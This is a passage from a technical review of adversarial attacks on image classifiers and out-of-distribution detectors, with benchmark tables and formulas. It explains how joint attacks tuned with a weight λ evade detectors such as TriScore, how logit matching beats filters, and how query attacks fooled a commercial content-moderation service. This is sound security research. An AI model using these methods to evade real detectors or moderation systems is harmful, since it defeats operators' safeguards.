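Take a photograph of a washer and a classifier with only four labels. The logits in this table are invented, and the last three columns follow from them:

| | Washer | Dishwasher | Stove | Microwave | Top probability | MSP score | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 10 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 0.981 | 0.019 | −10.02 |
| After DeepFool | 8 | 8.1 | 3 | 2 | 0.523 | 0.477 | −8.75 |
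| After PGD | 1 | 25 | 5 | 3 | almost 1 | 0.000000002 | −25.00 |

Both attacks change the classifier's label to "dishwasher". DeepFool puts that label only 0.1 ahead of "washer", so the classifier's confidence is low and both scores rise. PGD puts it 20 ahead of every other label, and both scores fall below those of the original photograph. A filter that flags high scores is therefore less likely to flag the PGD image than the original.

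Whether an MSP filter flags the DeepFool image depends on the classifier's confidence on clean images. On the decision boundary, the two largest logits are equal, so the top probability is at most 0.5 and the MSP score is at least 0.5. A filter with a 5% false positive rate flags practically every image on the boundary if fewer than 5% of clean images score 0.5 or higher, but misses many if more than 5% do. This could explain why MSP detects DeepFool much better on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet-1K. The CIFAR-10 classifier labels 95% of clean images correctly, compared with 76% for the ImageNet classifier, so it probably has low confidence on fewer of them.

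The energy score is harder to predict near the boundary because it follows the largest logit. With $K$ labels and $T = 1$,

$$-\max_k z_k(x) - \log K \;\le\; u_{\mathrm{energy}}(x) \;\le\; -\max_k z_k(x)$$

In the table, DeepFool lowers the largest logit from 10 to 8.1, which raises the energy score. If the attack had instead left "washer" at 10 and raised "dishwasher" to 10.1, the MSP score would have been almost the same as for the DeepFool image, but the energy score would have been −10.74, lower than for the clean image. An energy filter can therefore miss an image even when the classifier gives its top two classes nearly equal probabilities.

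### How far the features move

The logits also put a lower limit on how far an attack must move the features. Label $a$ leads label $b$ by $(w_a - w_b) \cdot h(x) + b_a - b_b$, where $w_a$ and $w_b$ are the last layer's weights for the two labels. To change that lead by an amount $m$, the attack must move the features by at least

$$\lVert \Delta h \rVert_2 \ge \frac{m}{\lVert w_a - w_b \rVert_2}$$

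In the example, "washer" starts 4 ahead of "dishwasher". DeepFool changes this lead by 4.1 and PGD changes it by 28. If $w_a - w_b$ has length 2, DeepFool can do this by moving the features 2.05, while PGD must move them at least 14.

The Mahalanobis score is the distance to the *nearest* class, so moving the features a long way doesn't guarantee a high score. PGD could in principle carry them into the middle of the ordinary dishwasher images, where the score is low. The score rises if the attack overshoots those images or moves the features in a direction where training features hardly vary. A short move that ends near the decision boundary can also produce a high score if the classes form tight, well-separated clusters, because few clean images then lie between them. This may be why the Mahalanobis detector still had an AUROC of 79.60 against DeepFool on CIFAR-10.

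Overshooting might also explain why KNN does much worse than the Mahalanobis distance against PGD on ImageNet-1K. KNN scales every feature vector to length 1, which removes most of the change made by an attack that mainly makes the vector longer. The benchmarks report detector scores but not the logits and feature changes that produced them, so the evidence for this whole account is indirect.

### TriScore's separate signals

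If the account were complete, the energy score would detect DeepFool better than PGD on every network. In the benchmark by Gursoy and Mansard, it does so only on ResNet-50. On RegNet, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T, it detects PGD slightly better than DeepFool, and BIM better still. Either the account doesn't apply to these networks, or the attacked images lost part of their perturbation before they reached the detector, as suggested in the last section.

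Gursoy and Mansard also examined how the three signals in TriScore relate to one another. They ranked images by each signal and measured how well the rankings agreed, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Each cell gives the correlation on clean images, then under PGD:

| | Energy and Boundary-Probe | Energy and transform consistency | Boundary-Probe and transform consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
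| ResNet-50 | 0.85 → 0.74 | 0.71 → 0.40 | 0.89 → 0.68 |
| RegNet | 0.30 → 0.44 | 0.51 → 0.55 | 0.68 → 0.73 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.27 → 0.30 | 0.31 → 0.34 | 0.78 → 0.79 |
| Swin-T | 0.45 → 0.50 | 0.50 → 0.58 | 0.76 → 0.76 |

On ResNet-50, clean images with an unusual energy also tend to get different predictions when mirrored or cropped. PGD weakens this correlation, as one would expect if it makes the energy look normal but leaves the wrong prediction unstable. On the other three networks, the correlation stays the same or rises slightly under attack. Gursoy and Mansard treat the correlations as only suggestive.

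They therefore also counted the attacked images that each signal flags and the other two miss. Each signal had a 5% false positive rate, and the images came from all ten attacks:

| Flagged only by | ResNet-50 | RegNet | ViT-B/16 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 3.6% | 9.2% | 2.9% | 2.5% |
| Boundary-Probe | 3.3% | 3.6% | 3.2% | 3.8% |
| Transform consistency | 8.9% | 1.6% | 2.7% | 2.4% |

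Most of these numbers are no better than chance, although Gursoy and Mansard conclude that the signals complement each other. If three filters each independently flagged a random 5% of images, each would be the only one to flag about 4.5% of them (0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95). Only energy on RegNet and transform consistency on ResNet-50 exceed that. Pooling the attacks also hides whether a signal caught mostly DeepFool images or mostly PGD images.

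The results for transform consistency under single attacks are more informative. Suppose that mirroring the washer image completely disrupts the perturbation, so that the mirrored copy gets the clean image's logits. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, which TriScore uses to compare the two sets of probabilities, is then about 0.19 after DeepFool and 0.65 after PGD, out of a maximum of 0.69. It is larger after PGD because the network is more confident in the wrong answer, so its probabilities change more when the perturbation is disrupted. In the measurements, too, transform consistency had a higher AUROC under PGD than under DeepFool on all four networks, by 11 points on ResNet-50. A second set of results in the same paper also has a higher AUROC under PGD on every network, although the difference on Swin-T is less than one point.

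The same comparison is impossible for the Boundary-Probe, which relates the margin between the leading labels to the gradient of that margin, because its two sets of results conflict. On ResNet-50 under PGD, one set gives an AUROC of 55.72 and the other gives 66.56, so the Boundary-Probe does worse on PGD than on DeepFool in one set and better in the other.

On clean images, the Boundary-Probe largely repeats what MSP measures, with rank correlations to the top probability between −0.68 and −0.88. To test whether it adds anything, Gursoy and Mansard fitted a straight line that predicts the Boundary-Probe from MSP on clean images, then used only the part the line didn't predict. This remainder was a poor guide to the classifier's ordinary mistakes, with AUROCs of 52 to 59. Under attack, its AUROC was 70.0 on RegNet, almost as high as the full Boundary-Probe's 70.5, and 66.4 on Swin-T, but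 only 55.2 on ResNet-50. So on RegNet and Swin-T, an attacked image can have ordinary confidence and still have a fragile margin.

### Heat maps and score histograms

Lorenz and colleagues used Grad-CAM to look for a trace of the attack inside the network. Grad-CAM draws a heat map of the regions that contribute most to a prediction, using the activations of a late layer weighted by their gradients. They compared the heat maps of each clean image and its attacked copy using the $L_2$ distance, which measures how much the maps differ point by point, and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which measures whether they have the same overall pattern. If both are high, the highlighted region has probably moved to another part of the picture. If the distance is high and the SSIM is low, the maps have little in common.

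DeepFool left the heat maps very similar on every dataset and network tested, although the maps for many individual images still changed a good deal. This fits the idea that attacks disturb the features less when they stop at the decision boundary. But a heat map shows where in the image the activations matter, and two similar maps can come from different feature vectors. Grad-CAM also computes each map for one label, so a map can change because the predicted label did.

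The result poses a problem for a definition in the same paper. Lorenz and colleagues extend Chen and colleagues' meaning-based definition by requiring that the heat maps of a clean image and its adversarial copy differ. If any difference counts, the requirement excludes little, but if only large differences count, it excludes many successful DeepFool images.

*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) compares how several detectors score different kinds of unusual input to a CIFAR-10 classifier. It plots histograms of the scores for FGSM images, mirrored images, images with 20% of their pixels blacked out, photographs of butterflies, and handwritten digits. The energy score, the Mahalanobis distance and SHE (another feature-based score) ranked the inputs in much the same order. FGSM images and mirrored images lay closest to the peak for clean images,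 while butterflies and digits lay further out.

Mirrored photographs and FGSM images both score close to clean images, even though mirroring rarely changes the right answer and FGSM is designed to make the classifier wrong. This is partly because FGSM often fails on CIFAR-10, as Lorenz and colleagues found, and the histograms don't separate the images that fooled the classifier from those that didn't. The histograms also seem to conflict with a general statement by Jaziri and colleagues that adversarial images hardly differ from normal ones in their pixels but produce drastically different features and outputs. Both can be true, because a feature vector can move a long way and still end at a typical distance from some class.

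Jaziri and colleagues prove that any single score has blind spots like this, as long as different pictures can share the same score. You can split the pictures with a given score into two groups and build a new distribution that draws more often from one group and less often from the other, but produces each score exactly as often as before. A filter that uses this score then flags the new pictures at its false positive rate. The theorem shows that such distributions exist for the energy score or the Mahalanobis distance, but not that DeepFool, PGD or any other attack produces them.

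### Distance from the training data and harm to the prediction

The scores in the two-attack example depend on the classifier, but a density score, such as the probability PixelCNN assigns to a picture, depends only on how typical the picture is of the training data. Kozyra and Reinert show with a simple experiment that such a score can fail to reflect what matters to the prediction.

In one experiment, researchers trained a small network to compute $y = x_2 - x_1$ from points in the plane drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution. They then shifted the distribution by a distance of 10 in various directions. A shift along $(1, 1)$ adds the same amount to both coordinates, so $y$ stays the same, while a shift along $(1, -1)$ changes $y$ by $10\sqrt{2}$, or about 14.1. The network's error depended strongly on the direction and was largest along $(1, -1)$.

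The density score was nearly constant. One can see why from the formula for the Gaussian, which looks the same in every direction. After the move, the average of $\log p$ is

$$-\log 2\pi - \frac{10^2 + 2}{2} \approx -52.8$$

whichever way the points went, compared with about −2.8 before. A filter based on density would reject points moved along $(1, 1)$ as readily as points moved along $(1, -1)$.

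TASTE, the detector of Kozyra and Reinert, followed the error much more closely. If $q$ is the new distribution and $f$ the model's output, its average value is

$$S_f(p,q) = -\mathbb{E}_q\left[\nabla f(x) \cdot \nabla \log \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\right]$$

For a Gaussian moved by $\mu$, the second gradient is $\mu$. If the network had learned the rule exactly, $\nabla f$ would be $(-1, 1)$ and the average would be $\mu_1 - \mu_2$, which is zero along $(1, 1)$ and 14.1 along $(1, -1)$. But that network would make no errors in either direction. TASTE therefore measures whether the data moved in a direction to which the model is sensitive, which often but not always goes with errors.

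Their second experiment used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They padded the images from 28 by 28 to 64 by 64 pixels, so they could shift a digit without cutting any of it off, and trained a convolutional network on them. Shifting the digits left both the accuracy and the average TASTE value almost unchanged. Rotating them lowered the accuracy and raised the TASTE value as the angle grew. Likelihood-based scores did not distinguish the harmless shifts from the harmful rotations.

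Neither experiment involves an attacker, and both average over a whole test set, so they don't show how well TASTE would filter individual adversarial images. But they do help explain Song and colleagues' finding that random noise fools a classifier far less often than an attack of the same size.

### Budget and number of steps

Kozyra and Reinert varied the perturbation budget on CIFAR-10 and found that MSP and energy filters got worse against PGD as the budget grew. This fits the washer example, since a larger budget gives the attack more room to raise the wrong label's logit above the others. That explanation is plausible but untested, because they measured the detectors' performance and not the logits. The budget can't explain differences between PGD and DeepFool in the same way, since DeepFool has no budget.

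The evidence on the number of steps is weaker. PGD takes more steps than FGSM, but it also starts from a random point, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the steps. Gursoy and Mansard ran PGD with its default settings and with 100 steps. The longer run made the energy score worse on ResNet-50, as the account predicts, but slightly better on the other three networks. It also used a different software wrapper, so the number of steps may not have been the only change. A clean test would save the image after each step of a single run and record its logits, features and detector scores.

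### Patches, architecture and the number of labels

On ImageNet, masked PGD changes a patch that covers about 7% of the picture. With Gursoy and Mansard's settings, each pixel value in the patch could change by up to 0.4 of the full range, about 25 times the 4/255 that ordinary PGD allows. The total change across the picture could be nearly twice as large as with ordinary PGD.

Lorenz and colleagues found that masked PGD, which changes only a patch of the image, is a little easier than ordinary PGD for logit detectors to catch and harder for the Mahalanobis detector. The features may still largely support the original label after a patch attack, which would limit both how far the wrong label leads and how far the features move. These benchmarks don't isolate this effect, because the two attacks differ in the area they change, how much they change each pixel and the total change.

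In Gursoy and Mansard's benchmark, results vary between networks under the same attacks, but this doesn't show that the architecture is the reason. The networks also differ in accuracy, from about 76% for ResNet-50 to 85% for RegNet on the 2,000 images used for the 40-step PGD test. The Boundary-Probe divides by a gradient, and how much that gradient varies between images may explain some of its results. The gradient varies little on ResNet-50, where its 99th percentile on clean images is about three times its 1st, compared with 11 times on RegNet and more than 20 times on the two transformers. Dividing by a nearly constant number hardly changes the ranking of images, so on ResNet-50 the Boundary-Probe mostly measures the margin, which would explain why it adds so little to MSP there.

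The number of labels is the least tested factor. The best available comparison is in the study by Lorenz and colleagues, which used the same type of network, image size and budget for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The energy score did worse against PGD with 100 labels than with 10. Clean images may give less decisive logits when there are more labels to choose from, so that a very confident wrong answer looks even more normal. But the number of labels may not be the cause, because CIFAR-100 also has only a tenth as many training pictures per label, and its classifier was less accurate, at 77%. On ImageNet-1K, Kozyra and Reinert found that the version of TASTE that uses all 1,000 labels does better than the version that uses only the predicted one, but they also caution that this doesn't establish the number of labels as the cause.

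## Experiments with attacks aimed at the classifier and the detector together

A detector-aware attack raises the classifier's loss while keeping the detector's score in the normal range, and the weight λ sets how much the score counts. The attack targets only the classifier when λ is zero, but if λ is too large, it tends to produce an image with a very normal score that the classifier still labels correctly.

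Researchers often use the term "adaptive attacks" for attacks aimed at both the classifier and the detector. One successful attack shows that a detector can fail, but a failed attack proves little, because a better-designed one might succeed. Several detectors withstood their designers' joint attacks but failed against other researchers' attacks.

### Ten detectors in 2017

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers against three kinds of attacker: one who doesn't know about the detector, one who knows how it works and how it was trained but not its parameters, and one who knows everything about it. Six of the ten detectors did much worse than reported even against the attacker who didn't know about them.

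Their attack has no perturbation budget, so they measured a detector's benefit by how much more the fully informed attacker had to change the picture. The table gives the average $L_2$ length of the change for four of the detectors:

| Detector | Data | Plain C&W attacks flagged | Change needed without detector | Change needed with detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" label | MNIST | 98.5% | 2.05 | 2.26 |
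| Separate detector network | MNIST | 98% | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Network reading inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 81%, with 28% false positives | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Dropout | MNIST | 75% | 2.05 | 3.68 |

The first two detectors flagged almost every plain attack on MNIST, but an informed attacker could evade them by changing the picture only 10 to 13% more. A high detection rate against plain attacks is therefore weak evidence that a detector is hard to evade.

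Kernel density estimation, another of the ten, is the most similar to today's OOD filters. It compares a picture's features with those of training pictures that carry the predicted label, and flags the picture if few are close. On MNIST, it forced an informed attacker to increase the change to a picture from 2.05 to 3.81, enough for people to start noticing it. On CIFAR-10 it failed even against plain attacks, because 80% of the adversarial examples scored as more typical than the original pictures. MSP and energy filters showed the same reversal under PGD in later benchmarks.

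The dropout detector runs the network many times, switching off a random part of it each time, and flags pictures whose predictions vary. It still caught 60% of the pictures produced by the first joint attack. Carlini and Wagner traced the attack's weakness to a loss that gradient descent could not minimise well. With a better loss, the attack succeeded 98% of the time, so the first result had overstated the detector's robustness.

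Dropout still made the attack harder. On CIFAR-10, the attacker had to change the picture about five times as much, and the change had an average length of 1.1. Carlini and Wagner considered dropout the only one of the ten methods that they had not completely broken, although people couldn't see the change. A length of 1.1 is also not large by the standards of later benchmarks, since changing every value in a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 gives a length of about 1.7.

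Two other results weaken the early evidence that adversarial examples are out of distribution. The 2017 statistical test for groups of inputs had originally needed only 10 to 100 inputs to detect adversarial examples. Against plain C&W attacks, it found no significant difference with 100 MNIST digits or even with all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The detector from *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* worked on MNIST because the pixels at the edge of the image are almost always black and attacks change them slightly. CIFAR-10 images have no such border, and Carlini and Wagner found no difference there that the detector could use.

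### A joint attack that got stuck

In 2018, Ma and colleagues proposed telling adversarial examples apart by their local intrinsic dimensionality (LID). It depends on how an input's distances to its nearest neighbours in a batch of clean examples are spread out. If $r_i(x)$ is the distance to the $i$-th nearest neighbour, then

$$\mathrm{LID}(x) = \frac{k}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log\left(r_k(x)/r_i(x)\right)}$$

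The value is high when all $k$ neighbours are about equally far away. Ma and colleagues computed it at several layers of the network and found it larger for adversarial examples than for normal pictures. They didn't intend it as a defence, but they tried a joint attack on it, which never succeeded.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, took this 0% success rate as a sign that the attack was faulty. The attack had no limit on how far it could change a picture, so in principle it could have turned a cat into an ordinary photograph of a dog, which a detector should accept and a classifier should label "dog". It failed because its gradient treated the current nearest neighbours as fixed, although they change as the picture changes.

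An attack aimed only at the classifier, seeking high confidence in the wrong label, was enough to beat the detector too. It cut the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 2% at a perturbation budget of 0.015, slightly under 4/255. The detector passed 97% of the attacked images, compared with 98% of clean ones, so between 95% and 97% of the attacked images were both misclassified and undetected.

KNN filters also depend on nearest neighbours, which change as the attack alters the image. A joint attack may fail against a KNN filter because it doesn't account for these changes, so its failure is weak evidence that the filter is robust.

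### Later defences that had faced joint attacks

By 2020, almost every new defence came with a test against attacks designed for it. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-examined thirteen defences from three leading machine-learning conferences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), and their attacks substantially weakened all of them. The original tests had often reused an attack built for an earlier defence, or used a loss that could rise without bringing the attack closer to success.

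One of the thirteen defenses, "The Odds are Odd", adds random noise to a picture and flags it if the logits change too much in certain ways. The paper reports that it detected 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that PGD pictures can be recognized by the classifier's unusually high confidence, and C&W pictures by how easily noise changes their label. An attacker can avoid both extremes by imitating the logits of a clean picture from another class. This attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught 17% of the pictures with one source of noise and 10% with ten. When the attack also took the noise into account, detection fell to 0%, below the false positive rate.

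This attack threatens many OOD filters because it doesn't rely on a weakness specific to one score. If an attacked picture has exactly the same logits as a clean picture of another class, both get the same MSP and energy scores, so a filter using either score can't flag one without flagging the other. The same applies to filters based on the Mahalanobis distance, KNN or ViM if the pictures' features match. Tramèr and colleagues matched features closely enough to beat another of the thirteen defences, a generative classifier with its own detector, on every CIFAR-10 picture they attacked.

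Matching doesn't automatically fool a detector that uses a separate network, such as PixelCNN, or one that also examines altered copies of the picture, as ODIN and TriScore do. Matching is much harder when the classifier has had adversarial training, according to earlier research that Tramèr and colleagues cite.

A defence called asymmetrical adversarial training kept part of its benefit. It has one detector for each label, trained to reject attacked pictures of other classes. In one version, an ordinary classifier picks the label and the matching detector accepts or rejects the picture. In the other, the detectors choose the label themselves. The table shows robust accuracy, the percentage of pictures on which the attack failed, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and a 5% false positive rate:

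| Version | Under the designers' joint attack | Under the stronger joint attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier plus detectors | 30% | 11% |
| Detectors choose the label | 55% | 37% |

Doubling the number of steps and restarting the attack ten times lowered these results by only one more point, so the remaining benefit is probably real. But ordinary adversarial training achieves more than 37% without rejecting any inputs, so an operator willing to retrain would have done better to train a robust classifier.

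### TriScore under a joint attack

The 2017 and 2020 studies mostly examined detectors built to catch adversarial examples. Gursoy and Mansard ran the same kind of test on TriScore, a post-hoc OOD detector. Their attacker knew the classifier, the detector and all of the detector's calibration values. They kept the other settings from their plain 40-step PGD test: 2,000 images for each of four ImageNet networks, a perturbation budget of 4/255 and a 5% false positive rate.

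One part of TriScore, the Boundary-Probe, divides by a gradient, so computing its own gradient takes a lot of computation. The attack therefore treated that divisor as a constant at each step. It also scaled the classifier's gradient and the detector's gradient to the same length before combining them, so that λ alone determined their relative weight.

The table shows the undetected misclassification rate at each λ. The last row, calculated from the number of pictures each network labelled correctly before the attack, gives the error rate with no attack and no filter:

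| | ResNet-50 | RegNet | ViT-B/16 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.25 | 96.0% | 97.2% | 82.4% | 98.9% |
| λ = 0.5 | 95.3% | 97.1% | 86.5% | 99.3% |
| λ = 1 | 70.7% | 87.4% | 80.6% | 97.4% |
| λ = 2 | 26.2% | 17.6% | 24.7% | 31.0% |
| λ = 4 | 24.2% | 14.8% | 20.2% | 21.6% |
| No attack, no filter | 24.4% | 14.7% | 20.0% | 19.0% |

At the λ most effective against each network, 86 to 99% of the pictures were both misclassified and unflagged. Swin-T had the lowest rate under the plain attack, 16.3%, but even a small weight on the detector's score raised it to 98.9%.

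The attack fooled the classifier on nearly every picture, so rejecting 5% of the pictures at random would have left about 95% as undetected errors. TriScore did worse than random rejection on three of the four networks. It kept a noticeable benefit only on ViT-B/16, and a stronger attack might remove some of that. Gursoy and Mansard ran the attack once per picture, without restarts, and used the same λ for every picture on a given network. An attacker who tried every λ on each picture and kept the best result would do at least as well.

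### Why a large λ makes the attack fail

At λ = 4, the detector's gradient is four times as long as the classifier's when the attack adds them. PGD uses only the sign of the sum, so the detector's gradient determines whether most pixel values go up or down. The attack then mostly makes the picture look normal to the detector and does little to change its label.

The two aims probably also conflict until the label changes. Much of TriScore depends on how far one label leads the others, so the easiest way to lower the score of a correctly labelled picture may be to strengthen the correct label. Once a wrong label leads, lowering the score in this way strengthens the wrong label, which serves both aims. This would explain why a small weight is enough to evade the filter, while a large one stops the attack from fooling the classifier.

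The last two rows of the table fit this explanation. At λ = 4, the undetected error rate is within 0.3 points of the ordinary error rate on three networks and 2.6 points above it on Swin-T. So most of the attack's remaining successes are probably pictures that the classifier already got wrong, and the attack only stopped the filter from flagging them.

Someone who had tested only λ = 4 could have concluded that TriScore withstands informed attackers. A joint attack with a single weight is therefore a poor test unless the researcher has good reason to think the weight is close to the attacker's best choice.

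### Whether the attacked pictures pass other filters

Gursoy and Mansard also tested five other detectors on the images designed to evade TriScore: MSP, MLS, GEN, GradNorm and the energy score. At a 5% false positive rate, each detector let through at least 99% of the images. Rejecting 5% of the images at random would have let through only 95%, so secretly replacing TriScore with one of these detectors would not have helped the operator.

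It is less clear whether the pictures got past the other five detectors because they evaded TriScore. Lorenz and colleagues had found that plain PGD at the same budget already lowers the AUROCs of MSP and the energy score to below 5 on ResNet-50. Gursoy and Mansard don't report how many of the plain-attack pictures passed these five detectors in the same test, so we can't measure the effect of the joint attack.

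All five also rely on logits or gradients, which overlap heavily with what TriScore measures. The test included no detector based on distances between features, such as KNN or the Mahalanobis distance. The Mahalanobis filter would have been more informative to test, because it caught nearly all the PGD pictures in the study by Lorenz and colleagues.

Gursoy and Mansard suggest that future versions could resist informed attackers by using randomness or steps without a useful gradient. The earlier studies give mixed support for randomness, which helped the dropout detector but not the detector from The Odds are Odd, and little support for hiding the gradient. Athalye and colleagues found that seven of nine defences from one 2018 conference relied on gradients that were hard to use, and they bypassed six completely and one partially.

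### Tests of detectors from 2026

Researchers now commonly test new detectors with joint attacks. *GraphRectify* (2026), which transfers a detector from one network to another, uses them for its final evaluation. *Learning to Verify* (2026) recommends attacking each detector directly and reporting how often the attack succeeds, so that a detector doesn't seem strong only because the attack was weak.

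*USAD* (2026) tests its statistical detector on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with an attack that subtracts the detector's statistic from the classifier's loss, giving both terms a weight of 1. Whether that is close to the attacker's best choice depends on the scale of the two terms. For TriScore, a fourfold change in the weight λ turned a successful attack into a failed one.

A wrongly set threshold can also make a detector look robust. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) tests several feature-distance detectors on CIFAR-10 pictures with very large changes, about 12 in $L_2$ length. One, a Mahalanobis variant with a separate covariance matrix for each class, flagged 100% of the pictures from a joint attack at every λ. But its threshold came from the same data used to fit the detector, and it also flagged 77% of new clean pictures instead of the intended 5%.

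In the same study, a KNN detector that compares only the directions of feature vectors flagged none of the pictures from the ordinary, non-joint version of the attack, while Mahalanobis-type detectors flagged some. The joint attack also evaded detection when the classifier had been adversarially trained. These attacks changed the pictures much more than the usual budgets allow, so the results don't directly show how the same detectors would do at 8/255.

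### Attackers without access to the detector

Lorenz and colleagues put defence against informed attackers last in their roadmap for OOD detectors and say they don't consider it the ultimate goal. Gursoy and Mansard likewise claim robustness only against attackers who ignore the detector. A practical argument for this position is that the joint attacks above assume an attacker who has the classifier's weights and every detail of the detector. Many real attackers can only submit images, and some won't know that a detector exists.

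Keeping a filter secret helps only if the filter stops attacks aimed at the classifier alone. Secrecy gains little for an energy filter if full-strength PGD already gets past it. It could matter more for the Mahalanobis filter, which caught PGD on ImageNet. But that filter did no better than guessing against DeepFool, so an attacker who happened to choose DeepFool could still get past it.

Keeping a detector's parameters secret also gave little protection in 2017. Carlini and Wagner trained two copies of the extra-label detector on separate halves of the MNIST training set, attacked one copy and tested the images on the other. The attack succeeded 98% of the time and needed an average change of 5.3, compared with 5.1 in the same experiment without a detector. For kernel density estimation, an attacker with only 5% of the training data did as well as one who knew everything.

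Not knowing the *classifier's* weights was the larger obstacle. With no detector in place, it raised the change needed for a successful attack from 2.05 to 5.1. Tramèr and colleagues similarly warn that attacks built on a substitute network usually succeed less than half the time, because even networks with the same design can differ a lot internally after training.

A post-hoc filter is easier to attack when the classifier's weights and the detector's code are both public, as they often are. An attacker who recognises the network then lacks only the detector's threshold and calibration statistics, and can estimate both from clean images similar to those used for calibration. An operator who trains a private classifier reveals much less to an attacker.

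Attackers can also learn from the system's answers. Athalye and colleagues argue that any convincing test should at least let the attacker query the network and know its design and training method. They see no point in limiting the attacker's computing time, since a slower attack doesn't make the defence more robust. Limits on queries are different because an operator can enforce them, for example by blocking a user after several rejected pictures.

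Tramèr and colleagues note that attacks that use only the final label can match gradient-based ones if they run long enough, though they do poorly against defences that use randomness. An OOD filter's practical value could therefore depend on how many queries it takes to get a misclassified picture past it, which neither Lorenz and colleagues nor Gursoy and Mansard measured. That number would matter a great deal for a website that accepts a few uploads per user each day, but much less for a classifier built into a camera or phone, where an attacker may be able to extract the network and the filter and run a joint attack offline.

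## Experiments with attacks aimed at the detector alone

Attacks aimed only at the detector make it either accept an out-of-distribution image, which shows something that isn't on the classifier's list of labels, or reject an in-distribution one. Chen and colleagues give the examples of a mailbox that the detector accepts and the classifier labels "stop sign", and a real stop sign that the detector rejects.

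Researchers usually report the effect of these attacks as an AUROC for separating normal images from foreign ones, not clean images from attacked ones. A value below 50 means that the detector tends to rate foreign images as more normal than the normal images.

### Foreign images that pass the filter

Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019), in *Better the Devil you Know*, attacked two detectors on CIFAR-10, each with a 5% false positive rate. One was ODIN. The other was a confidence-calibrated classifier, which learns to give nearly equal probabilities to synthetic unusual images. For each foreign image, the attack ran 100 steps of PGD towards a randomly chosen CIFAR-10 label. The table shows the share of attacked foreign images that each detector missed:

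| Source of the foreign images | ODIN, 8/255 | ODIN, 16/255 | Confidence-calibrated, 8/255 | Confidence-calibrated, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.8% | 97.4% | 46.4% | 47.5% |
| VOC12 (photographs) | 74.4% | 97.4% | 47.1% | 47.2% |
| Internet photographs | 81.6% | 98.7% | 42.5% | 45.4% |
| MNIST digits | 72.6% | 99.8% | 4.6% | 5.2% |
| Random noise | 0% | 4.2% | 20.9% | 21.9% |

Before the attack, ODIN had caught more than 78% of the images in every set. The attack raised the classifier's confidence in the chosen label, which also made the image look normal to ODIN, so it didn't need to use ODIN's score. Random noise images were hard to attack on this network, but on another network almost all of them evaded detection.

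The confidence-calibrated classifier looks more robust, but its results barely change when the attack's budget doubles. Sehwag and colleagues found that even an attack with an unlimited budget couldn't get close to a 100% miss rate. This suggests that the attack got stuck, as the early attack on local intrinsic dimensionality did. Sehwag and colleagues suspect that the network's gradients gave the attack too little information.

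They also tested MagNet, which uses an auto-encoder to reconstruct each picture and flags those it reconstructs badly. To succeed, the attack had to reach the chosen label and keep the reconstruction error low. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it succeeded on 97.3% of internet photographs and 90.1% of CIFAR-10's own pictures, so the task was slightly easier for an attacker who could choose any starting image.

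MagNet did much better on MNIST. At a budget of 0.3 of the brightness range, the attack succeeded on at most 1.2% of foreign images, compared with 32.3% of real digits. The foreign images had rebuilding errors about ten times the threshold, too large for the attack to bring below it. Darkening the images first, to resemble the black background of MNIST digits, raised the success rate to as much as 12%. Foreign images can be hard to disguise when normal ones are very uniform, but few applications have inputs as uniform as MNIST.

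A commercial system was also vulnerable. Sehwag and colleagues took 30 images of digits, clothing and random noise that Clarifai's content-moderation service had labelled "safe". Using an average of about 3,000 queries and no access to the network, they made the service label the images as explicit, suggestive, gory or drug-related. A flood of such images could waste human moderators' time.

### Large effects from a budget of 1/255

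Chen and colleagues attacked normal and foreign images at the same time. They altered normal images to push the predicted probabilities towards being equal for all labels, and foreign images to push the prediction towards high confidence in one label. For the Mahalanobis detector, they used the gradient of the detector's own score. Each attack took ten steps.

Their training method, ALOE, combines adversarial training with outlier exposure and perturbs both the normal images and the unrelated ones. If $U$ is the distribution that gives every label the same probability, ALOE minimises

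$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} -\log p_y(x+\delta)\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x'}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathrm{CE}(U, p(x'+\delta))\right]$$

where $x$ is a normal image, $x'$ is an unrelated one and CE is the cross-entropy. The first term trains the network to label perturbed normal images correctly. The second trains it to remain unsure about perturbed foreign images. The constant $\lambda$, here a training weight, was 0.5.

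The table gives AUROCs averaged over six sets of foreign images:

| Detector | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, 1/255 | CIFAR-10, 4/255 | CIFAR-100, no attack | CIFAR-100, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 91.61 | 10.34 | 0.12 | 71.89 | 2.39 |
| ODIN | 93.92 | 28.45 | 1.06 | 83.63 | 21.02 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 88.53 | 32.54 | 1.05 | 70.85 | 17.92 |
| Outlier exposure | 98.54 | 25.13 | 1.48 | 87.73 | 2.94 |
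| Adversarial training | 87.23 | 66.73 | 48.02 | 71.77 | 41.34 |
| ALOE | 98.34 | 91.26 | 75.52 | 83.72 | 61.20 |
| ALOE with ODIN | 98.55 | 92.69 | 78.83 | 85.75 | 66.61 |

A budget of 1/255 is enough to reverse the ranking of the first four detectors. ALOE prevents most of this damage on CIFAR-10, but its AUROC understates the remaining loss. At the threshold that accepts 95% of normal images, ALOE with ODIN accepts 4.5% of foreign images without an attack and 41.6% with one.

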